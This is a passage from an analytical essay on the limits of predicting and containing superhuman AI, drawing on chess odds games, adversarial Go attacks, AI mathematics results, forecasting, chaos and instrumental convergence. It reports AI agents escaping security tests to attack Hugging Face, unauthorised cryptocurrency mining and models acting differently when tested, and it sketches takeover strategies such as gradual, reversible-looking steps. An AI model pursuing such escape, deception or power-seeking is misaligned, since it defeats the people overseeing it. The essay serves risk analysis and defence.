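Blocking known routes is still useful. Software companies fix the flaws they know about, even though others certainly remain, and this makes attackers work harder. A slightly superhuman AI would probably rely heavily on routes that people can recognise, so blocking them could greatly reduce its chances. An argument can also rule out every route without a complete list, for example by showing that any route would break a law of physics, but a claim to have thought of everything depends on the list being complete.

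### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge's principle is usually a remark rather than a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to prove it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to show that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

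1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The second step works for chess, where anyone who can name a move can also make it. It doesn't work as well elsewhere, because someone who predicts a choice can make the same choice but can't always carry it out. For example, I might correctly predict that an AI will send personal messages to ten thousand people in the next minute, but I couldn't do that myself.

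A comment under *More on predicting agents* points out a gap in the third step of the proof. Suppose Alice always favours teamwork, Bob always favours independence, and each knows this about the other. They can predict each other perfectly, but each thinks the other is mistaken and sticks to their own approach. One may do much better than the other, who could have copied every decision but lacked the judgement to see that those decisions were better. This is a good objection to the proof as written, but it would matter less in practice, because people facing a superintelligence would presumably know that its choices were worth copying.

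Tools create a bigger gap in the proof. A beginner with an exact copy of Deep Blue could run it in another room and learn its moves in advance without being a grandmaster. The proof works only if it is limited to what people can predict with their own minds, or if the beginner and the computer count as one very good player. AI developers are in the beginner's position because they can run copies of their models before anyone else does. But they can't give a copy everything the original will encounter in the world, and the vending-machine results suggest that a model may act differently when it suspects a test.

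*Unpredictability and the increasing difficulty of AI* calls the earlier arguments brief and rather informal, and tries to rebuild the proof. It argues that a more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment. To predict the agent's actions, we would have to fit that better model inside our own worse one, which is supposedly a contradiction. The essay considers the objection that a simpler mind might compensate by being faster, and answers that smarter agents will usually be under pressure to be fast too.

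This version is clearer about where the difficulty comes from, but I don't think it's a proof either. A chemist knows far more about acids than I do, and I can still predict that she won't drink one. To predict a decision, we need only the part of the other agent's knowledge that affects it. The rebuilt argument makes it very plausible that prediction gets harder as the gap grows, especially for decisions that depend on what the smarter agent knows and we don't, but it doesn't show that every decision is impossible to predict.

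### Partial prediction

Yampolskiy's paper says that unpredictability leaves room for statistical forecasts that do better than chance. Two years later, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility results, marked his unpredictability proof as not rigorous, and questioned its definition of "superhuman". They also note that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability would be enough.

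How reliably we need to predict an AI's actions depends on how much harm one unexpected action can do. If an AI took a million actions a day and we could predict 99.99% of them, we would still fail to predict a hundred. That would be acceptable for a system that recommends films but not for one that runs a power grid.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a more exact account of partial prediction. It calls an AI "weakly predictable" in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one. The paper assumes that the observers know what the AI is trying to maximise, and that the AI correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the environment where they have watched it.

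Even then, prediction can fail completely. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, the first of which works for 40% of ordinary patients and the second for 60%. It then has to treat patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two different theories of the disease fit everything the observers have seen. Under one, the first treatment will work for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%; under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI will follow whichever theory it has learned, but its past behaviour is the same under both. The observers can work out only that the AI expects the second treatment's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the first's.

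The observers in this example would have difficulty even if the AI were no smarter than they are, because they are watching it from outside and the new situation differs from the old ones. Predictions improve when the new conditions were already common in the data, and Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when observers can rule a decision out. Ruling out one decision could be enough for safety if it is the dangerous one. But the method starts from a known list of decisions, and a strongly uncontainable agent might have options that nobody has listed.

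### What follows for safety

This proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, although he is surely right that people can still make AI safer. We can sometimes prove that all of a system's actions will have some property without knowing what any of them will be. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could be sure it would never move a bishop like a knight, because they had written it to consider only legal moves.

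A related argument uses computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. Suppose a program runs a second program and does something dangerous if the second one ever stops. Knowing whether the first program is safe requires knowing whether the second stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that the result is about arbitrary programs. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise prove things about particular programs, and they could try to design an AI that is easier to check.

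CSER admits that this doesn't make such systems predictable in practice. This matters for today's models because developers train them rather than write them line by line, and nobody can read what a model will do from its billions of numbers. A legal chess move is also much easier to define than a harmless action. If an AI's plan relied on facts we didn't know, we might approve the harmful step because it looked like the others.

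People could ask a slightly superhuman AI for a written plan and check it before anything happened. If a far superhuman AI proposed a plan they didn't understand, they could still refuse it, just as an eleventh-century king could have refused to let anyone build the strange machine in the sketch. Refusing would be safer if the AI couldn't act without permission and couldn't build something harmful out of steps that each looked innocent. But refusing every such plan would mean giving up most of what makes the AI valuable, which a company would find hard to sustain if its competitors were less cautious.

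*Unpredictability and the increasing difficulty of AI* therefore suggests trying to predict a very capable AI's goals instead of its actions. But a more capable agent pursues its goal more effectively, so a small mistake about the goal can do more damage, and our predictions would have to become more accurate as the AI improved. Deep Blue's programmers didn't have this problem because they had written its goal into the program. The developers of current models train them towards the behaviour they want and then test what they get. They may be able to guess that an AI would want useful things such as money and computers, whatever its final goal. But if they are wrong about the final goal, they can't use the AI's skill to predict a good result, because a more skilled AI would be more likely to achieve a goal they didn't choose.

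## Contests between unequal minds

We can predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner without predicting its moves, but only because both sides start with the same pieces. A digital-only AI would start without soldiers, factories or legal rights, and its human opponents would have all three. Nobody has measured how far a better mind can make up for such a handicap in a struggle for power, so the nearest evidence comes from games and other scored tasks.

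### What a lead in ability is worth

Chess players measure ability with ratings, using a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so equal players can each expect to score 0.5 per game. A rating lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to 0.99. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

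The best chess programs are rated about 3,600, while the strongest human, Magnus Carlsen, is rated about 2,840. The programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the two scales don't quite match, but a gap of roughly 800 points is consistent with their results against people.

A rating summarises past results under one set of rules. The game can also limit how large a rating lead is possible, as noughts and crosses does. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and we don't know how much a struggle for power leaves.

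### Giving away a rook

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that start with a piece missing. In November 2025, 17 strong players in Jerusalem played slow games against Leela with an extra rook, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). For decades it had seemed obvious that a master with this advantage would beat any computer in a slow game.

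Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which by Elo's formula corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook played like someone rated 2321, a little above the rating required for the FIDE Master title. It did this at blitz speed, on home computers, while playing up to a dozen games at once.

Stronger players have had trouble too. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. Nakamura drew when Leela gave up its queen but lost when it gave up a rook or a knight. His loss with an extra knight was a good result compared with those of other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 such games without a win, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*.

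Early in 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that challengers played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize. Nobody else managed even an equal score.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Score, Leela first |
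|---|---|---|---|
| A queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| A queen, for a knight | Felix Xie, the runner-up | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 32–25 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Under 3 minutes | Drawn |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Players from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
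| A rook | The Jerusalem players | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| A knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, a grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8–2 |
| A knight | Liang | Longer | 1.5–2.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Several hours | 3–4, with one game to play |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results for Liang. Benjamin's score comes from the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, in which Blass (2025) took part. With four of a possible eight points, Benjamin could no longer lose the match.

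Thinking time makes a large difference. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds, strong players perform about 600 points better in a slow game than in blitz. By the formula, that could raise their expected score from 3% to 50%. In slow games, he puts the break-even point at a rating of about 2600 for an extra knight and 2400 for an extra rook. A rating of 2400 is the level of an international master, which only a few thousand people have ever reached.

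The analogy suggests that people should try to slow things down. If a digital-only AI has to wait a week for a large payment or a chip delivery, people get some of the thinking time that helped Liang. A crisis that somebody must resolve within minutes would be more like blitz.

The Jerusalem players who won usually exchanged pieces until the extra rook decided the game, while Leela played to keep the position complicated enough for them to make a mistake. The extra rook was enough only for people who used it almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with more than 90%.

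Most people would not beat the chess engine Leela even if it started without a rook. Elo's formula predicts that Leela would score about 98% with that handicap against a club player rated 1600, although the true figure might be lower because weaker players can often draw against Leela by repeating moves. Nobody has practised stopping an AI takeover, so the officials who had to do it might be more like club players than masters, but the AI would be new to takeover too.

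Leela had a lot of practice playing with a piece missing. Ordinary chess programs assume that the opponent will find the best reply, so they give little weight to setting traps when they are a knight down. Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon* recounts how one of them, Komodo, lost clearly to a grandmaster under this handicap in 2020. Leela became much stronger at these games after its developers trained a network specially for them, and by December 2025 its handicapped versions had played more than a million games online. An AI could practice persuasion or intrusion many times, but not a whole takeover against the real world.

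A missing rook is also a small handicap compared with having no body. By the usual count, a rook is worth 5 of the 39 points that each side starts with. A player with only a king can't win, however clever, because a lone king can't give checkmate. But chess pieces never change sides, whereas nearly every route to power for a digital-only AI involves getting people to work for it. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is a closer comparison because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. A weak start matters less in a game like that, provided the weaker side survives long enough to capture something.

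### Move 37 and a blind spot

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose that move at one in ten thousand. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later admired it.

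The experts had failed to predict the move, which is ordinary Vingean uncertainty, but they also couldn't tell whether it was good even after seeing it. This is a small, real example of strong uncontainability. It was temporary, because people could study the game afterwards and learn from it. In the fourth game, Lee also found a surprising move, one that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, and he won.

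*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more serious weakness. A program trained only to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human, won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until its opponent captured the whole ring. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

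The ring is easy to defend against once somebody points it out. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat it. One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times more than it needs for superhuman play. Another used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

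They then ran nine rounds of an arms race between an attacker and a defender. The final defender could beat all but the last of the attackers it had faced. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, still won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search. The third defence, a different type of neural network inside the program, didn't remove the weakness either. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, points out that the defences did make new attacks harder to find.

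This is encouraging for people who might have to resist a far more capable AI, because even a player who is far stronger on average can have a weakness that a much weaker one can exploit. But the attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a frozen copy of their opponent, which people might not be able to do in a real conflict. Developers can do this with their own models, though they would have to find the weakness before they needed it. An AI could also use the method against the AI systems that guard computer networks, if it could get copies of them.

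### Answers that people can check

AI has no opponent in mathematics, but its results can be compared with a long record of failed attempts by clever people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of them in the few months before December 2026. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

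Some of the answers are remarkably easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, concerns maps that move each point of space using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. If such a map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, the conjecture says that another polynomial map must reverse it, so two points can never end up in the same place. In July, according to Guancha's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable found a counterexample. It moves the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

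- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's volume factor is −2 everywhere, where the minus sign means that the map also produces a mirror image. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which mathematicians had missed for 87 years and a reader can confirm by hand.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about many-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It says that you can get from any corner to any other along the edges in a number of steps that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to settle it. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof that takes a computer to check. The same release included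 a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which a later collaboration of Kalai's had also failed to settle.

According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some specialists thought the conjecture was true and others thought it was false, but most wouldn't have bet either way. Huiberts accepted the disproof without reading it because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. She got a figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest shape in the construction from an AI tool, so nobody will inspect it by eye.

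A reliable checker lets people trust a result they don't understand. This would be a good way to deal with a far superhuman AI if we could state what we wanted as precisely as a theorem. We can do that for "this map sends two points to the same place", but not for "this business plan won't leave the AI in control of us".

The solutions also look like the work of minds that people can still follow. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's answers to two unrelated problems, though he was stunned to see it there.

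Much of the advantage comes from numbers and speed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote roughly 100 billion words. A person thinking ten words a second without sleeping would need more than 300 years to get through that many. The scale of the work helps explain the result, which is still just as useful to whoever owns the agents.

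People can fall behind in reviewing AI agents' work even in a field with proof checkers. Gusev and Bernal Neira set their own agents to work on optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had more material than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but if the agents had been trying to hide something, they could have put it in the rest.

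### A tie and a failure

Forecasting is much less one-sided. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from the summer of 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

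de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a forecaster's view of the same change. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought that they were close, and a bot was leading that summer's main Metaculus tournament.

A tie in forecasting doesn't mean quite the same as a tie in chess, because luck can hide differences in skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and a fairly good one says 60%. One common method scores each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better. On average the perfect forecaster scores 0.21 and the other 0.22. But whenever the event doesn't happen, the worse forecaster gets the better score. It would take roughly 340 questions like this to distinguish the difference clearly from noise.

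So a much better mind might get only a slightly better score. Whether a slight advantage is useful depends on how often somebody can use it. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each of ten thousand equal, independent bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. An AI with a 51% chance of winning a single coup is in a much worse position, especially if it will be switched off if it loses.

AI still does worst at research work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, such as planning a project and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, not even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee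 standard. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble telling which findings mattered.

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it failed to do the work of Epoch's staff. This contrast is partly explained by how models learn. A developer can have a model attempt a million problems if a computer can grade the answers. Proofs are ideal for this, but nobody can automatically grade whether a report picked out the most important finding. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real work, partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade.

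### Politics has no scoreboard

| Contest | Are the rules fixed? | How do we learn who did better? | Role of luck | AI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a rook | Yes | The game ends | Small | Ahead of most masters, further ahead in fast games |
| Go | Yes | The game ends | Small | Far ahead, but with a blind spot in tests up to 2024 |
| Open problems in mathematics | Yes | Somebody, or a program, checks the proof | Almost none | Ahead |
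| Forecasting | The question and scoring are | We wait, over hundreds of questions | Large | Level with professionals |
| Epoch's research tasks | Only loosely | An expert judges the work | Moderate | Behind the staff |
| Politics and conflict | No | Often we never do | Large | Unmeasured |

AI is generally further ahead where the rules are fixed, answers are easy to check and luck matters little. This pattern comes from five cases, so it could be misleading. Developers can also train AI most easily for the cases where it does well, and they are working on the others. The bots almost caught up with the professional forecasters in a year, although luck affects world events as much as it did before.

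Politics and conflict combine features that these contests have separately. Opponents react, as in Go, but they can also change the rules, bring in allies or cut off an AI's electricity. Luck matters a great deal, as when the Depression helped Hitler. Nobody can replay a failed negotiation to see whether another offer would have worked, so players learn less from experience than they do in chess. An AI would find it hard to become as good at politics as Leela is at playing without a rook, because it couldn't practice over a million games.

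The closest measured comparison is probably the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games online, negotiating by text with people who weren't told it was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once, though it was much weaker at language than today's models. But all seven countries start with roughly equal forces, everyone has agreed to play, and nobody can remove a player by shutting it down.

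Breaking into computers depends much less on politics than some other routes to power do. It is closer to mathematics, because software has definite rules and an intruder usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked. We should therefore expect AI to gain a large lead in hacking sooner than in winning over a parliament. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which agents in its internal security tests found a way onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that no human had directed this. The incident was more serious than ROME's cryptocurrency mining because hundreds of agents worked together against another company.

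An AI that wanted power would probably do best to stick to this kind of work for as long as it could, earning money from software and breaking into systems whose defences it could test. In the takeover stories, it eventually needs people to build, guard or repair something. Its lead in mathematics and hacking would then help less, and its opponents would have more ways to use the physical advantages they started with.

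## What can still be said about outcomes nobody can imagine

A far superhuman AI would presumably have many plans that nobody has thought of. We can't measure the lead such plans would give it as we can in chess, where we know what counts as winning. People can still reason about these plans indirectly by looking for limits that apply to every agent, working out which means would serve almost any goal, or estimating how likely their own analysis is to be wrong.

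### Energy, light and hard problems

No amount of intelligence changes the laws of physics. One of them, Landauer's principle, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation at the precision commonly used for AI, more than 200 million times that minimum. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, engineers could in theory make chips about 200,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit.

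Landauer's principle also gives a rough ceiling on the brain's computation. According to *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, the brain's energy use would allow 10²² to 10²³ operations a second. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴, so the ceiling is at least a hundred million times higher than his figure. A digital-only AI would run short of electricity, which people supply, long before it reached the limit set by Landauer's principle.

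The speed of light matters a little more. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to get halfway round the world. To an AI running at ten thousand times human speed, as in Bostrom's example, a message to the far side and back would seem to take at least 22 minutes. Copies of the AI on different continents would have to work like colleagues who email each other, as people in many organisations already do.

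Some limits come from mathematics. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that people should discuss AI's limits using computational complexity, the theory of how many steps a problem takes to solve. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Cleverer methods do much better, but nobody has found one that is fast for every list. Adams accepted in April that nobody had proved this impossible, though researchers overwhelmingly expect that it is.

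Adams concludes that an AI faces hard problems just as we do, and that we could build barriers out of them, as cryptographers do. The second idea is a good one, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key has very little, however clever the thief is. But Kocher's timing attack recovered keys without solving the hard problem, and an AI could also ask someone for the key.

The first idea is weaker because the theory is mostly about methods that solve every case exactly, an objection made in *10 quick takes about AGI*. In the round-trip problem, for example, mathematicians had by 2006 found a trip through one set of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. For a delivery company, a route 2% longer than the shortest is good enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large reward. An AI trying to gain power only needs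 a plan that beats its opponents' plans, so it could succeed even if it is as unable as we are to find the perfect plan.

### Twelve bounces

Chaos is a more serious limit. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until it changes the whole outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with three discs at the top of a frictionless pinball table. Each disc has a radius of *R* = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least *L* = 5 cm.

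Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance *e*. Because the disc is curved, an error of *e* changes the angle at which the ball meets its surface by at least *e*/*R*. The bounce doubles that difference, so two possible paths leave the disc at least 2*e*/*R* apart in direction. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the paths are at least this far apart:

new error = *L* × 2*e*/*R* = (2*L*/*R*) × *e* = 5*e*

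The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If we start with an error about as wide as an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that we expected to hit the middle of the next disc might miss it completely. Starting with a smaller error wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. No mind can predict where the ball will go after about a dozen bounces.

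The example also shows that even a large gain in precision extends a prediction only a little. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after four bounces. A machine a million times more precise would lose track after 12. If politics were like this, a far superhuman AI could see only a few moves further ahead than we can.

But people can get good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, so they rarely need to know where it will go among the discs. We can use the calculation to set a limit on predicting the ball, but we can learn very little from it about the highest possible score.

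AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people. Chaos in groups of neurons typically takes less than a second to develop, so even an excellent copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. If that is right, an AI couldn't find the perfect thing to say by trying a thousand versions on a copy. The page suggests that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, though its author hadn't yet made the obvious comparison with the most effective brainwashing people have managed. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which one odd remark sets off a chain of events that ends in takeover. It is a much weaker reason to doubt ordinary persuasion, since the AI that beat the champion debaters did so without a copy of anyone's brain.

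### Planning years ahead

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) extend the point from pinball to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science. But they doubt that this would help it much with plans that take years, because the world becomes so unpredictable over that time that a simple rule of thumb does about as well as a brilliant analysis. They also argue that an AI's opponents would have AI too. They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over a competitor with AI engineers and a human chief executive.

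Their evidence comes from tests the Swedish army gave recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, although they earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a large company depended mainly on quick thinking, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

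This doesn't follow, because a job can require several talents at once. AI Impacts mentions charisma as one that might matter to a chief executive. Suppose success depends equally on ten unrelated talents, one of which is the kind the army measured. Someone three standard deviations above average overall would then, on average, be only 3 ÷ √10 = 0.95 standard deviations above average in each, which is very close to the Swedish figure. An AI wouldn't have to be limited in this way, since its developers could improve all ten.

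The tests also cover only the human range, so they can't show what happens far above it. And the line between short and long plans is blurry. A commenter under the essay pointed out that scientists plan for the long term too, citing Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof.

Barak and Edelman's point about learning is stronger. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that learns by trial and error gets its reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step plan, but in only one of about 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan. In 2022 this looked like a serious obstacle. Developers have partly overcome it for software tasks, which usually come with tests that the model can run along the way. Models have done less well at running a simulated vending machine for a year. These results so far fit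 the essay's claim that AI would be better as an engineer than as a chief executive, but the gap is closing.

### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can correct its course doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose the pinball player could reach in after every third bounce and return the ball to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. The error would grow to 0.5 mm, 2.5 mm and then 12.5 mm before each correction. It would never reach the radius of a disc, so the player could keep the ball close to that path for as long as they liked.

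In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) studied this trade-off with a mathematical model of someone adapting to a changing world. They found that short-run forecasts can matter much more than long-run ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. This finding depends on being able to adjust. The American Economic Association, in a summary of the paper, gives the example of a farmer who has planted the wrong crop and can't swap it two months later.

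A digital-only AI could adjust its plans during much of its rise to power. It could drop a business that lost money, or look for another helper when one stopped replying. A failed attempt at open takeover would be harder to recover from, because people who saw it would try to prevent another. The difficulty of predicting chaotic events therefore protects people most when an AI has to commit to a plan it can't revise. An AI could avoid such a commitment by gaining control so gradually that each step looked reversible.

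*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the limits of prediction can't be as severe as some people suggest, since limits that severe would also stop humans from carrying out plans. That is a little unfair to Barak and Edelman, who claim only that extra intelligence has diminishing returns. But the post is right to ask how much predictable structure people have left undiscovered, and it suggests that we have no good reason to assume there is hardly any. In politics, though, people have been looking for thousands of years, so we have no good reason to assume there is a lot left to find there.

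### What almost any goal would require

We may know more about what a strange agent would want than about what it would do. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would want some of the same means, such as money, information and continued existence. Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom popularized the idea. It is not enough on its own to make a useful prediction, even if it sounds obvious.

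In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests how much the claim lets us predict when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that it can only make more or less likely. He then assumes that the agent's goals are random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and that it always chooses whatever serves those goals best.

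Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something extra. If the first improves on the second in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is a simple example, because a surviving agent can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every choice. An example with ten possible outcomes and two positions shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other nine. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

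| Position | Chance of a good outcome if nine of the ten are good | Chance of a good outcome if only one of the ten is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Triple the odds of one outcome | 92% | 25% |

An agent should take the first position if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please, so we can't tell which position gives it the power it wants unless we know which kind of agent it is.

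Instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly every goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent could already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and nobody can get all of it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for a far superhuman AI, for which our lists of possible routes to power help least. A slightly superhuman AI without robots might well decide that seeking power wasn't worth the risk.

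Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random. Tarsney leaves open whether training will produce AIs that dislike power or use it harmlessly. And one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends all like the same pizza toppings, and they would give way if any one of them suggested different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. People and AIs would be in conflict only if they wanted different things and neither would give way.

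Instrumental convergence can help people defend themselves without a complete list of an AI's routes to power, though it can't show that an AI would succeed. Even a plan we couldn't understand would probably need computers, and a digital-only AI's plan would also need a network connection. Guarding chips, accounts and model weights might therefore block some routes that nobody has imagined. Nobody had expected ROME to mine cryptocurrency, for example, but the mining still set off a security alarm. This defence would fail if the resources a plan needed looked harmless. A medieval king who wanted to stop a rival from cooling a palace would have guarded the ice, but would have had no reason to guard the copper needed for an air conditioner.

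### Leaving room for a mistake

Another way to deal with unimagined outcomes is to give them a probability without describing them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that an expert's estimate of a risk is correct only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

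The expert usually provides only P(X | A), the chance of disaster X if argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

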